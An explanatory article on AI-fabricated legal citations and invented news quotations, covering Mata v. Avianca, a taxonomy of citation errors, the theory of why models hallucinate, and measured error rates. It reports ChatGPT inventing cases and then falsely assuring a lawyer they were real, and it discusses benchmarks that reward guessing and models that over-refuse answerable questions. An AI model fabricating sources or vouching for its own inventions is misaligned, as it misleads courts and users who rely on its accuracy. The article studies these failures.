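# Fabricated legal citations and false news stories produced by AI, and how such harms differ from existential risk

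## What fabricated citations and false AI news stories are

A fabricated citation is a reference to a court case, statute, book or article that does not exist. People occasionally invented such references before computers could write. Courts and newsrooms have encountered many of them since 2023, because lawyers, litigants and journalists now draft with language models. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to write. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is the best-known product built on one. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its supposed source does not support. In news stories, hallucinations include nonexistent books and invented quotations. People debating AI in public often discuss these everyday errors alongside existential risk, which means a risk of human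 extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

### Mata v. Avianca

In the case that made the problem famous, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck and injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador in August 2019. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit as too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives injured passengers two years to sue, and Mata had started this suit in February 2022. Avianca had gone through bankruptcy in the meantime, and a bankruptcy filing automatically freezes lawsuits against the debtor, so Mata's lawyers argued that the freeze had also paused (in legal language, "tolled") the two-year limit.

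Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* describes what the lawyers did next. Steven Schwartz did the research. He had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and family members, and he thought it was a "super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy tolls the time limit under the Convention, and it replied with general statements and no cases. When he asked for supporting case law, "specific holdings" and "more cases", ChatGPT described decisions that no court had issued. In the prompts that Castel quotes, Schwartz asked only for support for his argument, not whether it was correct.

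Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca (2023), in *Affirmation in Opposition*, declared under penalty of perjury that its contents were true. He had read it for style and had not opened any of the cases it cited. The brief's main authority was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The brief quotes *Varghese* at length, including exactly the rule Mata needed. The quotation relies on an earlier decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which the brief also quotes at length, and the *Zicherman* passage relies on *Miller v. United Airlines*, but none of the three cases exists as cited.

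Avianca's lawyers replied on March 15 that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. They named seven of the missing cases. The court also searched and could not find them all. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and on April 25 LoDuca filed excerpts, which were more ChatGPT output. Castel called the legal analysis in the *Varghese* excerpt "gibberish". The excerpt starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and one of the three judges it names sits on a different appeals court. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that the ruling was not authentic.

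No one at the firm admitted where the cases had come from until May 25. In *Affidavit*, Schwartz (2023) swore that he had been unaware that ChatGPT's content could be false, and attached screenshots in which he questioned it. Hackaday's *ChatGPT v. the Legal System* (2023) reproduces the wording. When he asked whether *Varghese* was real, the reply was yes. When he asked for a source, the reply contained an apology for earlier confusion, mentioned a double-check, and placed the case in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial legal databases. When he finally asked whether the other cases were fake, the reply was that they were real. The same text predictor had written the cases, so its replies added no independent evidence.

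It is unclear whether Schwartz checked with the chatbot before filing and trusted its answer, as people often say. His May affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked before one of the two filings. In a June 6 declaration, he said instead that he had asked after the court's May 4 order, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. He also admitted at the hearing that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. Castel took the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

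On June 22, 2023, the judge imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named on an invented opinion. In a separate ruling that day, in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Castel (2023) dismissed Mata's claim as too late. That ruling relies on real decisions, including one from 2014 in which a passenger made the same bankruptcy argument in a New York federal court and lost. So Schwartz had asked ChatGPT for authority on a point where the real authority went against his client, and he would probably have learned this from a proper search.

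### What a reference is for

American courts decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, and a lawyer who relies on one has to tell the judge where to find it. Georgetown Law Library describes a case citation as a reference to the place where a book prints the case, and the same reference also retrieves the case from a database. The sanctions ruling can serve as an example. In its published form, Castel's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) has the citation 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, and a lawyer who wanted to quote his remark that "many harms flow from the submission of fake opinions" would write:

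*Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 448 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)

| Part | In this citation | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* | The parties; here the person suing comes first |
| Volume | 678 | The volume of the series |
| Reporter | F. Supp. 3d | The series: Federal Supplement, third series, which prints decisions of federal trial courts |
| First page | 443 | Where the case begins |
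| Pincite | 448 | The exact page that holds the quoted words |
| Court | S.D.N.Y. | The federal trial court for the Southern District of New York |
| Year | 2023 | The year of the decision |

The parts of a citation overlap, which helps expose mistakes because the name and the page number have to lead to the same case. The invented citation in the Mata brief, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), looks flawless. "F.3d" is the Federal Reporter, third series, which publishes federal appeals court decisions, and it does have a volume 925. But the reference leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court that begins on page 1291. Anyone who looks up the reference can find the error quickly, but even someone familiar with legal citations can't detect it from the citation alone.

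A judge cannot know every decision, and the lawyers on each side have an interest in presenting the law in their favor. The system works because an opponent, who has every motive to find fault, can look up the cases cited. If a cited case cannot be found, the opponent has to spend time showing that it does not exist. This is harder than reading a case, because a failed search might mean either that the case is fake or that the database is incomplete. Schwartz relied on this ambiguity when he explained at the hearing that he had supposed the case might be unpublished or difficult to access.

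Newspapers also depend on references, but less formal ones. A news story doesn't cite a volume and page, but it names the speaker, report, book or official, so a doubtful reader can ask the speaker or look for the book. Quotation marks indicate that the words are the person's own. Some of these references are harder to check than a court decision. An interview may leave no public record, so an invented quotation can go undetected until the person quoted reads it.

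### Five kinds of citation error

A citation can be wrong without being entirely made up. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports five kinds of error in real court filings. The scheme covers only law, but each kind has a fairly close counterpart in news.

The simplest kind of fabricated citation is to a case that does not exist, such as "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a self-represented ("pro se") litigant cited in a Nevada case. The newspaper equivalent would be a summer reading list that recommends a novel its supposed author never wrote.

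A case name mismatch pairs the name of one real case with the reference for another. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision of a federal court in New York. An article that credits a real study to the wrong journal, or links to a different study, contains the same kind of error.

An incorrect pincite names the right case but the wrong page. Liu and colleagues give the example of a reference to page 514 of a volume, altered to page 511. The error is trivial in a short opinion, but in a long one the reader can spend an hour searching for the passage, and the wrong page number can hide the fact that the passage isn't in the opinion at all. A news story makes an equivalent error when it cites a real 300-page government report but gives a page that is about something else.

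A verbatim misquote puts words in quotation marks that do not appear in the source. In one example the researchers constructed, a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" becomes one that "resides within those exclusions", which keeps the meaning but makes the quotation false. The same error occurs in journalism when a model summarizes a politician's argument and a news story prints the summary as a quotation. The politician may well agree with the summary but never said those words.

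Finally, content misrepresentation means citing a real case for something that isn't in it. Other writers call this misrepresented authority. For example, a lawyer told a Pennsylvania court that *Blackwell v. Eskin* requires a person suing for defamation to show the precise words and their origin, but the case contains no such requirement. An automatic news summary would fall into this category if it attributed a claim to a real article that doesn't contain it.

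The Mata papers, the first famous instance, contained four of the five. *Varghese* did not exist. *Zicherman* is the name of a real Supreme Court case, but the citation given for it belonged to a case involving the Miccosukee Tribe. The *Varghese* passage attributes a quotation to *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real decision that does not contain those words. It also cites *Kaiser Steel v. W.S. Ranch*, also real, on the effect of the bankruptcy freeze, which that decision never discusses. The real names probably made the invented opinion more convincing, since a reader who checked only whether *Kaiser Steel* existed would have been reassured.

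A legal reference can also mislead in ways that these five kinds don't cover. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, call the invention of cases the simplest failure, and give an example that would pass all five tests. A person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A model answers yes and cites the rule that sets a 30-day limit. The rule is real, and the model reports it accurately. But the next paragraph of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the answer is wrong for this person. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, adds the error of citing real cases that a later court has set aside. She also cites a count of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material. Fake cases get most of the attention, partly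 because they are the easiest of these errors to prove.

### Honest error, carelessness and deception

The same false citation can result from an innocent mistake, carelessness or an intent to deceive. These cases differ in what the person who filed or published the citation knew and did, which the text alone does not show.

The Mata case includes a clear example of an honest error. The lawyers whom Schwartz and the firm hired to defend them listed three of the fake cases in their own brief's table of authorities, then noticed the error and corrected it unprompted. Castel called it an innocent mistake. He also discussed an earlier case in which a judge declined to sanction a junior lawyer who had relied on a client's signed statement and on false documents in the firm's files, because the lawyer had no apparent reason to suspect them.

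Careless use means copying a model's output into a filing or an article without looking anything up. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. Poor research breaches that duty, but Castel distinguished it from bad faith, which he had to find before imposing sanctions because he, not Avianca, had raised the question. Bad faith covers lying and also "conscious avoidance", where a person is aware that something is very probably false and avoids confirming it. Castel found that LoDuca signed the March brief in bad faith because LoDuca had made no inquiry. Many people would call that carelessness, but the finding is easier to accept because Castel also found that LoDuca had obtained extra time by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation.

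Castel cited an earlier case, which did not involve AI, as an example of deliberate deception. A lawyer had forged a magistrate judge's order and circulated it, leading his opponent to withdraw an application. Schwartz's conduct was less calculated. He denied any intent to deceive, and the judge accepted that he had not sought financial gain. The conduct most likely began as careless reliance on a tool he did not understand, and became deceptive when the lawyers kept defending the cases after learning that nobody could find them. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had told the truth soon after Avianca's reply in March.

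False news stories vary in similar ways. A reporter may misread a date, and the paper prints a correction. An editor may publish a model-written list without looking up any of the titles. Or a website owner may order a model to write up an event he knows never happened. In that last case, the model may follow its instructions perfectly, so the story is not a hallucination in the sense of a model's error. A more accurate model would not prevent it, because the falsehood comes from the person giving the instruction.

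## Why language models invent cases and quotations

A language model produces false citations the same way it produces correct sentences. It writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually one of the more probable, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

ChatGPT cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), a case that does not exist. Nobody recorded the model's probabilities, but the steps are easy to reconstruct in outline. Legal writing very often follows a statement of law with a case, so a case name was a likely continuation. In an argument about the Montreal Convention, the second party is usually an airline. The volume, reporter, page, court and year then follow in a fixed order, which is easy for a large model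 to learn because its training text contains an enormous number of such citations. The year also fits, since volume 925 contains decisions from 2019.

The volume and page numbers in a citation can't be worked out from the case's name. Nothing in the name Varghese, for example, points to volume 925, page 1339 of the Federal Reporter's third series. That series runs to 999 volumes, most with more than a thousand pages, so a case could begin at any of about a million places. If the training text paired a name with its numbers many times, the model gives those numbers a high probability. If the text never paired them, the probability spreads over many numbers that look right. The software still picks one, and the resulting citation looks the same on the page as one learned from the training text.

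Once a language model has begun to invent a citation, it is unlikely to stop and admit that there is no such case, although that would be the honest course. Lawyers don't publish briefs that break off in the middle of a citation to make that admission. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes the general point that training text rarely contains such retractions of invented statements, so a model rarely writes them.

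Kalai and Vempala argue that writing one token at a time is not a statistical explanation for hallucination. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a system that produced whole documents at once, with the same probabilities, would make the same errors. They accept that today's neural networks may write an opening that they can't finish truthfully. But they also point out that the trigram models of earlier decades, which predicted each word from the previous two, caused little trouble with hallucination, mostly because their output was gibberish.

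### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala asked how many falsehoods a model would produce even if its training text contained none. They studied pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which developers fit the model to a large body of text. A model that fits this text well becomes roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

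Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. One of their examples is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A reader who missed the post cannot infer it. Arithmetic is different, because someone who has never seen the statement 572 < 120,523 can still tell that it is true.

A method devised by Alan Turing can estimate what share of such facts the training text missed, by counting the items that appear exactly once in the sample. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, she should expect about one in five of her next sightings to be of a species new to her list. Similarly, if 20% of the facts in the training text occur once, about 20% of the facts in fresh text of the same kind will be missing from the training text.

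A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen. It cannot tell which of those are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, because Wilkins could have eaten any number of other lunches in other places. Nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version of the result, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (F/H) − 7/√n

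where M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, C is the model's miscalibration, F/H is the ratio of true facts to possible falsehoods of the same type, and n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, M = 0.2, C = 0.02 and one true fact per million possible falsehoods, the bound is 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 17%. So roughly one in six of the facts of this type that the model generates would be false, although every document it learned from was true.

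The proof makes four assumptions about facts:

- each document contains at most one;
- the training text contains no false ones;
- false statements far outnumber true ones;
- no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others.

It also assumes that the world doesn't change and that the model writes without a prompt. Errors in the training text would usually increase hallucination. But Kalai and Vempala concede that real text might also lower the minimum rate, for instance because documents contain several related facts. They also construct an artificial model that is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate no higher than the share of facts seen once, which shows that the bound can't be raised much in general.

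### Recognising and producing true statements

The next version of the theory covers errors of any kind and includes models that can answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect writing to an easier task, which is to label statements as valid or invalid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test without further training. One looks up the probability that the model gives to each statement and marks the statement valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

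error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at that single threshold.

A model can make two kinds of mistake on the test. It can give a false statement a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, which is more than twice that statement's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. It can also give a true statement a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model assigns about the right total probability to statements below the threshold, so if the true ones receive too little, the false ones receive the rest.

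A birthday that never appears in the training text is a simple example. Of the 365 possible dates, one is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it marks every date invalid. It classifies all the wrong dates correctly but misclassifies the right one, which makes up half the test, so its error rate on the test is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and a model that picks a date at random has a true error rate of 364/365, or 99.726%.

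The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. For birthdays, the theory gives the same result as the earlier one about facts seen once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove this minimum.

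### Why invented references fit the theory badly

Kalai and Vempala, who proved these theorems, conclude that there is no statistical necessity for a model to invent references, although people often cite the theorems to explain fake court cases. A book or an article usually appears many times, in catalogues, on personal pages and in other people's references, because authors and institutions want readers to find their work. Three years later, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the point in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text.

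They call this a poor-model error, and counting letters is a simpler example. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" instead of "1" across ten trials. The model receives text as tokens such as "D", "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word and got the count right. Both models had the information they needed, but only R1 processed it in a suitable way.

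Court decisions probably fall somewhere in between. Other judges and textbooks cite a leading Supreme Court case thousands of times, so rarity is a poor explanation for a model getting its citation wrong. A short trial court order may appear only once on the open web, or only in a commercial database, so the argument about rare facts should apply more strongly to it. In the Mata case, even a model that recalled every citation correctly could not have given Schwartz the support he wanted, because the real authority contradicted his position.

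### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and avoid confident falsehoods. This post-training reduces hallucination, and it also tends to disturb calibration, so the minimum error rates above no longer apply in the same form. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent things because developers choose between models using tests that reward guessing.

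On most tests a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. The 2025 preprint examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit for uncertainty, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fairly good answer that contains a hallucination.

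The remedy they propose is to subtract points for errors and to announce the penalty in the question. Let t be the confidence that an examiner wants a model to have before it answers, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1−t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. A model that is 60% confident would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain.

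| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.50 |

(The preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) A lawyer might want a much higher threshold than any in the table. At t = 0.99 the penalty for an error is 99 points, which may be fair for a fake case in a signed brief.

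In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. They added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The safeguard reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, the usual measure of performance. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for OpenAI's GPT-5, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the researchers subtracted a point for each error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. They then stated the penalties in the questions. At 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

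This establishes the direction of the incentive fairly well, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from it. Some evidence from training also supports that direction. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models, though the experiments used a mathematics dataset rather than citations. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, report a 2025 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that extra training in reasoning raised models' scores on reasoning tests but made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. *I-CALM* (2026) notes earlier findings that training on human ratings can make a model's language more overconfident. Human raters may therefore contribute to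 the problem along with the benchmarks, and changing the benchmarks would not necessarily change what customers like to read.

### Familiar names

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if something inside it distinguishes what it has learned from what it has not. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations using only a model's internal activity, token probabilities or answers to follow-up questions. A model may therefore contain usable information about what it has not learned even when it confidently writes something false.

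*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, traces how internal features shaped the answers of the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. By default, one group of features pushed the model towards declining to answer. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activated "known entity" features that suppressed the refusal. An invented name, Michael Batkin, did not activate them, and the model declined. When the researchers activated the known-entity features artificially, the model produced a false statement about Batkin.

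The same work includes an example close to a fabricated citation. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people wrote. The researchers proposed that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall any particular paper of his. If that is right, the check detects whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model can recall the requested fact. That would explain false references that attach an invented article to a real scholar, or an invented holding to a real case. But the evidence comes from one small model from 2024, and the method shows only part of what happens inside it.

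### What retrieval fixes

Retrieval means fetching documents from a database or the web and giving them to the model before it answers. This helps with the weakest step in writing a citation, which is recalling which number goes with which name, because the model can copy both from a document. Kalai and Vempala think a fact database is worth consulting even if it contains only facts from the model's training text, since the network stores those facts unreliably.

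The search may fetch the wrong document, or the right one may not exist. A careful researcher would then report finding nothing suitable. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models do this, using CaseHOLD, an existing set of questions built from American court opinions. Each question shows a passage in which a court cites a case, with the holding (what the case decided) left blank, and lists five candidate holdings. Demir added a sixth option, "none". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none" was correct. Six ordinary language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly inexpensive models on their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do better. The multiple-choice format may also make a model more likely to choose a holding. Still, a model is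 in much the same position when a search engine returns five similar but wrong results.

Even when the search finds the right document, the model may misread it. Lou and Shin describe tests with long prompts in which models did best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end, and substantially worse when it was in the middle. Long court opinions tend to have their important sentences in the middle. Taranukhin and Shwartz mention a subtler failure from a published audit of legal research tools. The tools found bankruptcy material on the right topic but overstated how far a rule was jurisdictional, meaning that it limits the court's power to hear a case. A link to such a source makes the answer look checked, even though the source doesn't support it.

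A model may also fill gaps in the documents from memory. According to Lou and Shin, Joren and colleagues found in 2025 that leading commercial models often answered questions even when given too little context, and that adding more text without the answer made them more confident. This is worrying for retrieval, because a failed search usually returns something, and a few pages of nearly relevant text can be worse than none. Kalai and colleagues add that retrieval does not solve the grading problem. If the search finds nothing conclusive and the exam gives no credit for saying so, the model still gains by guessing. Commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinate less often than general chatbots, but they still hallucinate, at rates given in the next section.

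### From summary to invented quotation

A model can produce a false quotation even when it has been given the full text of a speech or interview. Kalai and Vempala note that models summarising a document sometimes add facts that it does not contain, even when told to use only that document. Researchers call such errors closed-domain because the answer is supposed to contain only information from the source.

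A quotation must reproduce the speaker's exact words, while a summary can use "exclusions" or "carve-outs" equally well. At each step, a language model may assign a synonym almost the same probability as the speaker's own word. If a model copied each word correctly 99% of the time (an illustrative figure, not a measurement), a 25-word quotation would have about a 78% chance (0.99^25) of being copied exactly, so more than one in five such quotations would be altered. In news stories, quotation marks very often follow words such as "the minister said", so a model can produce the marks because they fit the form and then continue with a paraphrase.

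A model can also invent quotations over a series of requests. Suppose a reporter asks for notes on a long transcript and later asks for an article based on the notes. The notes contain paraphrases, but the article needs quotations, so the model may put quotation marks around its own paraphrases. If the transcript is no longer in the prompt, the model cannot recover the exact words, however carefully it writes the article.

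When there is no transcript, a quotation is a good example of an arbitrary fact that appears once. A councillor's remark at a town meeting may be on only one web page, and Kalai and colleagues name town meeting notes among the sources whose facts tend not to recur. The theory of rare facts fits such remarks better than it fits famous books or cases. A model can learn how councillors talk about parking from thousands of examples, but it has at most one example of what this councillor said about it.

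Invented quotations from a supplied document are also the easiest of these errors to prevent, because ordinary software can search the document for the quoted words and flag any quotation that does not match. Kalai and Vempala argue more generally that a system that can verify statements against the source text can filter out those that fail, so closed-domain errors are not statistically unavoidable.

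### Asking the model to confirm

Schwartz got no independent evidence when he asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real. Such a conversation also makes the model more likely to answer "yes", because earlier text already describes the case in detail, and text that treats a case as real usually continues to do so. Researchers call it snowballing when an early error makes later ones more likely.

A model's confirmation that its citation is real may be weak evidence. Suppose that 30% of a model's citations are fake, and that it confirms 95% of the real ones and 80% of the fake ones. Out of 1,000 citations, it will confirm 665 real ones and 240 fake ones, so about 27% of the 905 confirmed citations will be fake. The chance of a fake has fallen by only about three percentage points, but the user is probably much more confident. These figures are invented, and a better model would do better, but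 approval is weak evidence from any checker that approves most of what it should reject.

Asking a model the same question again can expose an error. If it gives three different birthdays for one person in three separate conversations, at least two are wrong, and the user learns that without looking anything up. The safeguard in the *Nature* experiment used such disagreement. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Asking a system with different faults helps. Demir found that accepting the best language model's choice only when a decision model agreed cut wrong citations by half. A decision model is built to return a probability for each option instead of text. Taranukhin and Shwartz warn, though, that models used to judge legal answers share some of the failures they are supposed to catch. Checking a citation in a court's own database avoids those failures.

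### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several writers have argued that language models will always hallucinate. Xu and colleagues gave a formal argument in 2024 that no computable model can learn every computable function, so a model that people use as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong. Kalai and Vempala deny that hallucination is inevitable, although the title of their paper seems to suggest it. Their result concerns calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful.

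Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and responds to everything else with "I don't know". They write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", meaning models fresh from pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same argument for a general audience. Accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but a model can abstain from answering them.

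The reply is logically sound, because errors are inevitable only for a model that must answer everything. But hardly anyone would want the system it uses as an example, and the measures of abstention show why. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that do not exist and counts every response other than an abstention as a hallucination, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

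In legal work too, more cautious models can leave answerable questions unanswered. The most careful model in Demir's test, a decision model called Jev, wrongly chose a holding in 30% of the questions that had no correct one. It also declined to answer 26% of the questions that did have one, while the ordinary language models declined fewer than 8%. Demir argues that a wrong citation is worse than an unnecessary abstention, because the citation can end up in a filing while the abstention only means one more search for a lawyer. Someone without a lawyer may see it differently. Taranukhin and Shwartz count a blanket refusal as a failure because it withholds procedural information that the person could have had.

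The pessimistic view looks too strong for fabricated citations. Published court decisions form a finite list, and a program can block any reference that is not on it. Compiling a complete list would be expensive, but no theorem rules out this approach. Misrepresentation of real decisions is harder to prevent, because a lookup can confirm that *Kaiser Steel* exists and begins on the stated page, but a person or program still has to read the decision and judge whether it supports the sentence in the brief.

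## How often models get citations and news wrong

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles how lawyers and self-represented litigants use chatbots. They collected real court filings that contained invented citations and reconstructed prompts that could have produced those filings. One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation to deny a plaintiff a waiver of court fees. It includes the details that she works part-time as a substitute teacher, earns well below the poverty line and cares for an elderly parent, along with an instruction to cite relevant cases.

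The researchers gave 92 prompts of this kind to eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025. Each model had been the default for free users, who probably include most litigants without a lawyer. The documents contained more than 8,000 case citations, or about 11 each. The researchers checked every citation in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project.

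About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the last model in the series. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Comparing GPT-5.1 with the lowest earlier rate makes a difference easier to find, but p is still only 0.007 after correcting for the seven comparisons available. The increase therefore seems real for these prompts, though the experiment doesn't explain it.

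These rates are a lower bound, because the researchers counted a citation as false only if it led to no real case or to a case with a different name. They did not count wrong page references, altered quotations or real cases that don't support the argument. They would not have counted the Mata brief's misuse of *Kaiser Steel* either.

The rates may still overstate the risk in ordinary legal work. The prompts came from filings that had already gone wrong, so they may over-represent subjects on which models do badly. A chatbot that searches a case database before answering may also do better.

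### A brief with 30 citations

An error rate of 1.23% sounds low, but a brief contains many citations. If each is false with probability r, and the errors are independent, the chance that a brief with n citations contains at least one false one is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 citations is wrong is about 31% at GPT-4o's error rate (1 − 0.9877^30) and about 87% at GPT-5.1's (1 − 0.9343^30).

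| Citations in the brief | At 1.23% (GPT-4o) | At 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | At 25% (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 49% | 94% |
| 30 | 31% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 52% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A model would need an error rate of about 0.03%, or one false citation in 3,000, for a 30-citation brief to have a 1% chance of containing any false ones.

Assuming independence probably makes these figures somewhat too high, because false citations are likely to cluster. A model that has no real authority for an argument may invent several cases for it, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*, *Zicherman* and *Miller*. If false citations always came in pairs, a brief at GPT-5.1's rate would still contain about two on average, but the chance of it containing any would fall from 87% to 64%.

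A few spot checks give little protection at these rates. If a 30-citation brief contains two false citations, a lawyer who checks five at random will miss both about 69% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations in each document. If a model halved its error rate but doubled its citations, each brief would contain as many false citations as before, and there would be twice as many citations to check. Easier drafting may also lead to more filings. Liu and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cheng-chi Chang, who compares this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it.

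Newer models cite more obscure cases. Half of the cases that the GPT-3.5 models cited had themselves been cited more than 500 times in case law, which makes them landmarks that a judge might recognise. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105 citations. More varied citations may improve a brief, since a little-known decision can be closer to the client's facts than a famous one. But obscure cases are harder to check, and free databases are more likely to lack them.

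GPT-4o cited the widest range of cases of any model in the test and had the lowest rate of false citations, so obscure cases are a poor explanation for GPT-5.1's higher error rate.

### Earlier studies and the Japanese bar exam

Older studies report much higher rates. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose models questions about real federal court cases. According to Demir, the models hallucinated at least 58% of the time. In a preregistered study, Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval, some of which vendors had marketed as free of hallucination. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

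Dahl's figure is also a minimum. In one task, the researchers gave a model a case's citation and year and asked what the case had decided. They labelled an answer as hallucinated if it was inconsistent with a second answer from the same model, so a model that repeated the same mistake passed. Liu and colleagues later compared 300 of these answers with the real opinions in Westlaw, choosing a sample that favoured answers labelled as correct. The original labels marked 185 of the 300 as hallucinated, but 258 (86%) were wrong.

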